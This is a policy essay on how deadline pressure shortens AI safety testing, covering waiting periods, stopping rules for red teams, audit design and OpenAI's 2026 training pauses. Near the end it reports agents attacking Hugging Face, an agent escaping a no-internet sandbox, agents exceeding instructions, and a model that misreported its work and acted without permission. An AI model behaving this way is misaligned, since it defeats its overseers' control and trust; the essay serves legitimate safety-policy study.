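AI evaluation has a similar weak point wherever one person relies on another's records to know when to check something. If an engineer changes a model's safeguards after the test and doesn't log the change, the testers won't know to retest it.

### Can anyone test these theories?

Researchers usually build accounts of this kind by working backwards from an accident, when they already know which decisions mattered. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, warn that knowing the outcome biases how people judge the decisions that led to it. They also point out that a decision's quality is only loosely connected to its outcome. Their book opens with a parable in which managers ask how anyone knows that the proposed safety improvements will be worth their enormous cost, and the experts hesitate to answer.

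Some of Rasmussen's claims are especially hard to test. He argues that if a company had prevented the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later, but nobody can rerun history to find out. An investigator who reads through ten years of any large company's records will also probably find some check that became shorter, whether or not the company had an accident. A fair test would be to identify companies that shortened their checks, before anyone knew whether they would have accidents, and then count how many did. The comparison between Alaska Airlines and US Airways is a crude version of such a test, with mixed results.

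Hollnagel's later work distinguishes "Safety-I", which tries to prevent things from going wrong, from "Safety-II", which studies why they usually go right. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked in safety engineering for 40 years, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a straw man, because hardly any engineers work the way Hollnagel describes, and that he gives almost no examples or citations to show otherwise. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes money and attention away from methods that work. Leveson has an interest in the dispute because she developed part of the rival approach she recommends, but her complaint about the missing evidence doesn't depend on that.

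Leveson also objects to Hollnagel's claim that safety, when it means preventing bad outcomes, competes with productivity. She argues that preventing accidents usually makes organisations more productive, because accidents are so expensive. She is probably right about the long run, and if so, an organisation that understood its own interests would have little reason to cut its checks. But a manager who cuts a check saves its cost today, while the accident may come years later, under another manager or not at all. Under either view, managers could cut checks that their organisation would have been better off keeping.

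Hollnagel's defenders can answer part of Leveson's criticism by pointing out that, as she acknowledges with some frustration, he recommends continuing the established methods alongside the new ones. The practical disagreement may therefore be smaller than her language suggests, and mostly about how to divide limited resources. Dekker and colleagues make a more positive case for studying normal work. They argue that in very safe industries such as aviation, counts of errors and incidents poorly predict the next accident, because accidents now arise from combinations of ordinary actions.

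Dekker and colleagues draw on studies of air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers that operated with almost no serious failures. Staff in the most effective of these organisations distrusted their own success, and even assumed that a successful run made future success less likely. People who shorten a check because the last result was clean assume the opposite. But the researchers chose organisations that had done well, just as accident investigators study ones that failed, so they can't tell how many others shared these habits and failed anyway. One of the original researchers, Todd La Porte, concluded that the habits might be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

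None of these objections affects the arithmetic of clean results. What remains uncertain is how often organisations overlook it and keep cutting.

### Signs of the loop in AI testing

Nobody has documented the whole loop at an AI developer or evaluator. Documenting it would take a series of statements showing that the same organisation shortened a test, pointed to the lack of trouble afterwards and then shortened the test again. Public documents record a few of these steps, but never in sequence.

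Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests is the closest example, because a clean result helped justify a practice that could have made that result less reliable. Anthropic's system cards from May and September 2026 have no section on time pressure. The practice may have ended, or it may have become so ordinary that nobody thought it worth reporting. Vaughan's theory would predict the second, but that doesn't show it happened.

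METR also left most of the sabotage question out of a later evaluation, and OpenAI reportedly skipped fine-tuning tests on its newer models, but neither argued that past success had made the checks it left out unnecessary.

Some evidence points the other way. The known testing windows from 2025 and 2026 show no steady decline. After the failed retest of GPT-5.5, OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of attack and repair on the next model. OpenAI later delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards. Safety researchers use the term "sacrifice judgment" for decisions like this, in which an organisation gives up some speed to keep a margin of safety.

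The loop is probably weaker for common jailbreaks than for aircraft parts. Users often publish a working jailbreak soon after a model's release, so a developer that tested too little would find out quickly. Rare and serious misuse gives much less warning, because an attacker who gets help with a weapon has a strong reason to keep quiet. Years without a known case could persuade a developer that its short tests for such misuse are good enough.

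Past results are also a weaker guide in AI than in aviation. Alaska Airlines could at least cite years of service with the same type of jackscrew. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the strength of the safeguards can change greatly in that time. Finding no problems in one model is therefore little reason to shorten the test of the next.

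## Safeguards: minimum time, stopping rules and disclosure

A developer that decides how long to test while a launch date approaches will usually find reasons to test less. It can guard against this by deciding, before testing begins, the minimum time testers will get, what result allows them to stop, and what they will publish about their effort.

### Minimum time in law and company policy

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the most specific official figure for testing time. The chapter, part of the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it promise to give their evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most of the risks and test methods it covers.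 Because this is only an example, a developer could defend a shorter test by arguing that the method was already familiar.

Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough staff, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they should see the model's reasoning and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators should get the same resources as internal ones, and the developer may not store or analyze their test runs without permission.

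A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than another that has already gone through the full process. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot, because evaluators such as METR already have more models to test than they can handle.

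AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators quoted by miclchen, also says that substantially new systems often need 20 business days. Both figures seem to come from practitioners' judgment rather than from an experiment that varied the time.

Outside evaluators have often had much less time. According to miclchen, UK AISI spent eight days on Claude Opus 4.5, and the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight on GPT-5.5. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release, although its active work took about three weeks. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A guaranteed 20 business days might have changed that decision. SecureBio ran tests it already had, so the short window may have limited its work less.

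In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum testing time but no minimum. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before release, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A developer that offered three days would still comply, and the order neither makes testing mandatory nor lets the government veto a launch. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House finished a detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders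 could not find out about it.

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties can expose a short test, but they don't by themselves guarantee testers a set number of days, because a developer can be transparent about a three-day test by describing it accurately.

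Industry guidance is also vague about time. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a developer's safety reasoning work best with "sufficient time for thorough analysis", which each company can interpret as it likes. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Without a deadline, an auditor can be thorough, but the company can launch its model before the audit is finished.

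### A waiting period for each checkpoint

All these arrangements concern access before a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned about harm from internal use or theft of an unreleased model. A minimum period would have to start earlier to cover those risks.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before internal deployment. A developer would compute a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and file it with an auditor. For a fixed number of calendar days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers would initially set the period at ten days and might raise it to as many as 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those that appear in long tasks or large groups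 of agents, take longer to find.

Changing even one number in the model produces a different fingerprint, so a developer can't begin the minimum period with one checkpoint and then use another. The auditor can keep the record without a copy of the model, but somebody would still have to check which checkpoint the developer's staff were using.

The rule has several limits and exceptions:

- The developer may continue training a checkpoint during the wait. annawang rejected a ban on this because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the next model could then be a larger jump.
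- The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Models below a certain level of ability are exempt.
- In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly repaired one could stop. A higher body must then confirm or cancel the decision.

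Suppose a developer files a new checkpoint every five days, and each one must wait ten days before staff can use it. After the first wait, staff always have a model that is between 10 and 15 days old. With a 90-day wait, the model would be between 90 and 95 days old. Work continues in either case, but with a slightly older model.

The coverage rule compares each new model with the last one that waited, so small improvements add up. If a 10% gain counted as substantial and each new checkpoint were 4% better than the one before, the third would be about 12% better than the last model that waited and would have to wait. But someone has to measure the gain before safety testing starts, and if they do too little elicitation, a much stronger model could appear to fall below the threshold and avoid the wait. annawang proposes a penalty for developers who wrongly claim an exemption but doesn't specify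 its size.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a narrower version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for a US law that would require testing and auditing, and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. During that time, a company could still use the model for other work, which annawang's rule would forbid.

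Anthropic has adopted a 14-day minimum time as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and considers the period hopelessly short. The quoted wording restricts what Anthropic does with the model for 14 days but doesn't commit Anthropic to any testing during that time.

### Objections to a minimum

A developer can obey a waiting period by leaving its model untouched on a server and learn nothing about it. Even the hospital that made its doctors spend at least seven minutes on colonoscopies did not find more growths. A minimum should therefore specify work as well as time, as the EU's Code partly does by listing staff, access and computing power.

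Calendar days can also be misleading. Ten calendar days contain six to eight working days, depending on the start day, less than half the EU's figure. Fourteen contain ten working days, so if testers got access on the first morning, Anthropic's waiting period would be just long enough for the ten-day schedule described earlier, with one retest.

When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, it moved staff to security and monitoring, then found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This suggests that extra time is more useful when a company assigns people to use it, but the number doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many Anthropic would have found anyway.

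Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a period of public use instead of an empty wait. A company could not use any model to build a successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. Millions of users would try things that a small team would not, but they would also suffer the consequences of any flaw, so this rule could supplement a test of the safeguards before release but not replace it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use continue, which would let the company keep building with a model that few outsiders have seen.

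A minimum can also become a maximum. A company that tests only as much as its regulator requires, like some of those Ren and colleagues studied, would stop at the end of a 20-day minimum regardless of what it found on day 19. Proposed periods have also tended to shrink before taking effect. The US government's draft figure fell from 90 days to 30, and Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but his own company, Anthropic, adopted 14. The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter period to pressure to keep up with competitors, although Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

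Even if 20 business days became everyone's maximum, many outside evaluators would have more time than they do now. UK AISI, for example, would have more than twice the time it had for Opus 4.5. But evaluators who now get more than 20 days would lose time, such as the private firms that had over a month with GPT-5.6. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of the minimum becoming a maximum by making it only one of the conditions for finishing a test.

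Delay also has drawbacks. Users wait longer for a useful product, the developer's staff support evaluators for longer, and a rival who doesn't wait may get ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

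The two forecasts agree closely, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence. The forecasters also regard the delay as a benefit and would like more of it. Someone who mainly wants the medical and economic gains from AI would see the same four months as a loss. Neither forecast estimates how many flaws testers would find during the delay, which is the benefit that matters most for testing.

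### Stopping when new findings dry up

A minimum time sets the earliest point at which testers may stop, but they also need a way to tell when they have done enough. How often they still find something new is a better sign of that than the number of hours left in the budget.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Ecologists have since used it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen, and software researchers have applied it to automated bug searches.

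Suppose a red team has made N attempts, and n₁ of the flaws it found have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will show a new flaw is:

n₁ / N

Any one of the N attempts, had it come last, would have revealed a new flaw only if no other attempt had shown that flaw. If each attempt shows at most one flaw, this condition holds for n₁ of the N attempts, where n₁ is the number of flaws that appeared exactly once. The next attempt should therefore have a chance of about n₁/N of revealing a new flaw.

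The algebra gives the same answer. If flaw i appears in each attempt with probability p_i, the chance that attempt N + 1 shows a flaw the team has not seen is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N over all flaws. The average value of n₁/N is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). Their terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p_i, which is close to 1 for a rare flaw.

If a team has made 400 attempts and six flaws have each appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new flaw is 6/400, or 1.5%. The team can expect to find about one new flaw in the next 67 attempts. If nobody repaired anything and attackers then made 10,000 similar attempts a day, about 150 a day would reveal a flaw the testers had never seen.

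The estimate changes as testing continues. New flaws add to n₁, while seeing a flaw for the second time reduces it. An invented test might go like this:

| Attempts so far | Different flaws found | Flaws seen exactly once | Chance that the next attempt shows a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 11 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 400 | 15 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 800 | 18 | 4 | 0.5% |

If the money ran out after 100 attempts, the team would stop while one attempt in 20 still led to a discovery. A client who had agreed beforehand to continue until the estimated discovery rate fell to 0.5% would pay for 800 attempts and learn of 11 more flaws. Most clients will also want to cap the cost. If the team reaches the cap first, it can publish its latest estimate so that readers know the search was unfinished.

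The team should make a separate estimate for each risk area. Suppose it made 50 of the 400 attempts in each of eight areas, and all six flaws seen only once came from the same area. The estimate for that area would be 6/50, or 12%, compared with 1.5% overall. The team should also set a stricter limit where a flaw could do more harm, because the formula counts all flaws equally.

Small counts make the estimate imprecise. With only six flaws seen once, the true chance could easily be half or twice the estimate. A team that checks after every attempt and stops as soon as the estimate falls below the limit will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. It would do better to check at fixed points, such as every 100 attempts. A team that has found no flaws gets an estimate of zero, which is far too reassuring. It should use the 3/n bound instead, which is 0.75% for 400 attempts.

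### How attackers break the assumptions

The formula assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. Unlike the animals an ecologist traps, an attacker can look for exactly the methods that the testers left out. If a team tried only attacks in English, its estimate of 1.5% doesn't cover attacks in Zulu. An attacker who has found one working method will also use it in every later attempt, even if the testers would have found it only once in a million attempts.

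Testers can also distort the estimate by repeating an attack. If the team in the example ran 10,000 more versions of one failed attack, n₁ would still be 6, but the estimate would fall from 1.5% to 0.06%. A team in a hurry could therefore satisfy the stopping rule in an afternoon. This would be harder if all versions of an idea counted as one attempt.

The testers also have to decide which flaws count as the same. If they treat six role-play jailbreaks as a single flaw seen six times, n₁ drops by six. Sometimes that is correct, because one repair would block them all. But the decision is a judgment, and testers who want to finish will be tempted to merge, so they should write down the rule for merging before they start.

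The estimate applies only to the system the team tested. If the developer changes the safeguards, the team has to restart the count for anything the change could affect.

A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If one attempt in 20 still shows something new, the test is clearly unfinished, but if almost none do, the team may only have run out of ideas. For example, Gray Swan's older automated attacker rarely got past Claude Opus 5, but the stronger one usually did. A sensible rule would require the team to try a different attacker or new testers once the estimate is low, and to stop only if they also find little.

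### Days reserved for retests

If the launch date is fixed, a stopping rule that keeps the team searching until it finds nothing new can leave even less time for repairs and retests, or none. The developer should therefore count back from the launch date and reserve that time before planning anything else.

The EU's Code requires a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable and adds safeguards to assess the risks again from the beginning. But it doesn't set aside a separate period for this, so a developer could use all 20 business days for the first assessment.

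One round of repair and retesting may not be enough. Suppose a repair takes one day, a retest takes another, and each repair has a 70% chance of passing. With two days reserved, there is a 30% chance of reaching the launch date without a working repair. With four days, this falls to 9%, and with six to 2.7%. These numbers are probably optimistic for safeguards that are hard to repair, since UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6. A spare round would also help when a retest goes wrong, as it did when OpenAI sent UK AISI a faulty configuration of GPT-5.5.

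The time reserved for retesting fails as a safeguard if everyone treats it as spare. When a model arrives three days late, somebody will suggest using the retest days to catch up. The developer can prevent this by deciding beforehand that late access will either delay the launch or reduce the number of risk areas tested, and that the published results will list any area the team drops.

### Reporting the test budget

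In May 2026, OpenAI published a list of what reports by outside evaluators should state, as far as security and confidentiality allow. It includes the claim that the test should support, the tasks, the exact system and safeguards, the methods of elicitation, and the checks for problems such as cheating and leaked answers. It also asks for the budget, which consists of:

- the number of turns, meaning exchanges between the tester or harness and the model
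- the number of tokens
- the number of attempts, including retries
- wall-clock time, meaning how long the test took from start to finish
- the cost of running the model and, where it applies, the expected cost of each success

The cost of an attack can change how serious a result looks. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though the low success rate makes the attack sound unreliable.

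OpenAI also recommends that evaluators report a score as a lower bound if it was still rising at the largest budget they could manage. This follows from the token-budget results, in which models kept improving up to the limit. Likewise, if testers were still finding new jailbreaks when time ran out, the number they found is a minimum. But OpenAI warns that a test with far more resources than real attackers have could exaggerate the danger.

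The list was written with automated tests mostly in mind. It doesn't ask for the testers' working hours, the date on which they got access or the tests they had planned but did not run. Those are the details that a reader would need to notice the effects of a late start. An effort statement for an invented test of a model's cyber safeguards could cover them in five lines:

1. **System:** checkpoint 7, with the final safeguards in place for only the last four days.
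2. **Time and people:** ten working days of access; three testers; 190 working hours, including 40 for setup.
3. **Budget:** 400 attempts based on 35 attack ideas; up to 30 turns each; 120 million tokens; $2,400 in model costs.
4. **Planned and dropped:** 12 days, 600 attempts and two retests planned. Access began two days late, so the team dropped all 200 attempts in languages other than English and the second retest.
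5. **Reason for stopping:** the deadline. The team found 15 flaws and saw six of them only once, so about 1.5% of similar attempts would show a new flaw. The total of 15 is a lower bound.

Without the fourth line, a reader might assume that the safeguards withstood testing in every language. The fifth line shows that the team stopped because its scheduled time ran out, and that more testing would probably have found more flaws. Writing all this down would take less than an hour.

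Disclosure depends on honest records, and auditors have shown how easily people leave hours off a timesheet. Disclosures about a closed model are also hard to check. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that nobody outside the company can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the transcript is complete. If the developer filed the checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, the auditor could at least confirm that the system in use is the one that was tested. The testers could file their plan on the same day, so that a team that ran out of time could not quietly shorten it afterwards and report that it had dropped nothing.

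A detailed statement can also help attackers. If it says that the evaluator didn't test requests in other languages, attackers might start writing requests in those languages. For serious risks, the evaluator could give the full statement to the auditor and the regulator and publish only the hours spent, the number of attempts and the reason for stopping. This would tell the public that the test was cut short without revealing what it missed.

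## Safeguards: payment, independence and checks on the testers

Testers who would rather not find anything can produce a weak test even if the developer gives them 20 days and publishes all their hours. How they use the time depends partly on who chooses them, who pays them, who checks their work and who can act on their findings.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed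 that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

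- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
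- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both:

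| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining it.

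Plants in the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system strongly influenced it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

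The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because the researchers introduced the first three together and then added the bonus at every plant in the new system. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faced no backchecks could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If auditors were not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them customers. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too small could not afford to measure anything.

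Their cost estimates support the first of these arguments. An auditor who started taking real measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. Many auditors would have earned more by inventing the readings, so the higher fee alone probably doesn't explain why they stopped. There is also some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but other changes at that time could have contributed.

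A second experiment tested whether more inspections alone would be enough. The project hired retired staff of the regulator to inspect some plants more often, raising inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results in which these plants received more citations for violations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The researchers think the threat of punishment was still too many steps away from the inspection. An AI developer that orders more tests without giving anyone the power to act on them could also see little improvement.

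### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

The Gujarat system suggests how the common fund that Tech Policy Press proposed for AI evaluators could work. Each developer would contribute according to its size and notify the fund when it had a model ready. The fund would then choose a qualified evaluator at random, agree on the scope and pay a fixed fee that covered the planned hours, including time to read transcripts. A second evaluator would repeat part of the work on a random sample of models.

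Paying for the tests is the easy part. If six developers each submitted four models a year, each test cost $500,000, and the fund repeated one test in five in full, the fund would need $14.4 million a year. For comparison, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts told Fortune the computing power for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

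Finding evaluators would be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and METR already has more models than it can handle. If only three evaluators were qualified for a particular test, a developer could soon learn what to expect from each, even if they were assigned at random. A reliable income would help evaluators hire and train staff, but hiring and training take years. Frequent rotation would also waste time, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

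Secrecy is another obstacle. An evaluator would need to use a developer's unreleased model and perhaps read the model's reasoning, which is more sensitive access than auditors needed to measure smoke at a plant in Gujarat. Developers now choose who gets this access and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. They could reasonably object if the fund picked an evaluator with weak computer security or close ties to a competitor. The fund could let developers reject an evaluator for a stated reason, but a developer that did this often enough would again be choosing its own evaluator.

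A fund also can't buy access that developers don't want to give. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists on its website, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without the companies' help. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, but about 30% of the plants in the new system still submitted no report. If a fund were voluntary, the developers that most need testing would probably not take part.

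*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors helping to enforce them.

Backchecks would need the most adaptation for AI testing. A college can measure the same chimney two weeks later and show that the auditor's number was wrong. A second AI evaluator can likewise rerun a benchmark, but if neither evaluator finds a jailbreak, both may simply have searched too little.

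### Woods's design for a safety organisation

Better-paid outside evaluators can report a flaw, but someone at the developer still has to decide whether it is worth delaying a launch. NASA had a safety office when the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The official investigation found that the agency had failed to balance safety against intense production pressure. When NASA planned changes to its safety office, US congressional staff asked the safety researcher David Woods how to design one that could resist this pressure. He answers in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012).

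In his account, safety staff tend to have "cold water and an empty gun". They raise questions that hold up a project, but have nothing to offer when managers ask how to fix the problem without ruining the schedule. Managers then learn to work around them. Safety staff have more influence right after an accident, but lose it as memories of the accident fade.

Woods argues that a safety organisation needs four qualities. It should be:

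- **Independent:** It has its own funding, which headquarters doesn't control. Its leaders are chosen outside the normal chain of command and answer to someone outside it.
- **Involved:** It takes part in everyday decisions. For example, it might own the technical standards, decide who may depart from them, review whether a flight is ready and define what counts as an anomaly.
- **Informed:** It finds out how people actually do the work, which often differs from what managers imagine.
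- **Informative:** It uses what it learns to show managers where they have underestimated a risk, and to direct money and staff there.

He acknowledges that these qualities conflict. People who join in daily decisions can come to share the managers' view of them, while those who stay independent may end up counting incidents from a distance. He expects constant tension with senior managers, who will sometimes try to dominate the safety organisation, so he puts great weight on separate funding and leadership.

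For an AI developer, the most useful of these powers may be control over waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard. Suppose the standard requires a successful retest of the safeguards before each release. If the retest failed because of a faulty configuration, as with GPT-5.5, the product team would have to ask the safety organisation for a waiver before proceeding, which would create a record of who accepted the risk and why. The safety organisation would also need the resources to offer an alternative to granting or refusing the waiver. For example, it might keep two experienced testers and some computing power in reserve so that it could offer to run the retest over a weekend.

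That reserve addresses what Woods calls the basic paradox of such conflicts, which is that safety investments matter most when an organisation can least afford them. A team that is already late will not spend its own budget on another test, but it may accept one that someone else pays for.

The design should also make sacrifice judgments easier by protecting the people who make them. Suppose a two-week delay costs $10 million, and there is a 5% chance that the extra testing prevents a disaster costing $500 million. The delay prevents $25 million in losses on average, so it is a good decision. But 19 times out of 20 the extra testing will prevent no disaster, and the delay will look like a $10 million mistake. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date would be unwise to make that decision often. Someone whose pay and career don't depend on the launch can make it repeatedly, as long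 as others judge it by what people knew at the time.

Woods's design is an expert's proposal, based on accident investigations and studies of complex organisations. Nobody has tested it in a randomised trial, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the changes in Gujarat.

### Who can delay a release

Third-party evaluators cannot block a release, and under the executive order of June 2026, the US government cannot either. The developer decides whether to release, and it matters who inside the company can make that decision.

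OpenAI said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. Such a committee has some of the independence Woods recommends, but directors who meet occasionally can't be much involved in daily work and depend on others to tell them if a test was shortened.

Staff closer to the work have gained a narrower power to pause it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how the company now monitors models during training and testing, and Astra whenever it uses tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

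This rule is useful because it stops an activity unless somebody proves that it is safe, whereas ordinarily somebody who wants to stop a project has to prove that it is dangerous. A team too busy to finish investigating in time therefore has to stop the activity. A developer could apply the same principle to launches by automatically postponing a release if the retest isn't complete. OpenAI's rule doesn't apply to launch decisions, though, and pausing a training run or a test probably costs less and attracts less attention than missing a launch date.

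### OpenAI's halts in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped training twice and withheld a model that was nearly ready for release. These are the clearest public examples of an AI developer making sacrifice judgments, which are decisions to give up production goals to reduce risk.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a large group of its AI agents was attacking Hugging Face, and shut them down. It then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and announced this on 18 August. OpenAI attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.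 Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

According to Forlini, OpenAI had already committed in the framework to pausing development at the Critical level. Such a commitment helps because the company makes it before anyone knows which launch it will delay. But OpenAI paused only some of its work and kept developing products for customers.

The improvements were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and again paused training of its most advanced models. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, a few hours before the pause, the company had disclosed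 other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

This time, OpenAI made more red teaming a condition of resuming training. It said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack the system again, but it set no date for this retest. Training resumed about four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

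On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October, after its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

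Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) calls it a cancellation. Zeff's account helps to explain the difference, since OpenAI planned to focus on making later, more capable models safer. UK AISI was testing one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 10 November. OpenAI therefore did give up something, but only one version of the model and probably a few weeks.

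The withheld release is the most encouraging of these decisions because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had used the model, whereas the two training pauses came after agents had escaped. An earlier case falls in between. In July, OpenAI said it had paused its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, because monitored use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and restored access.

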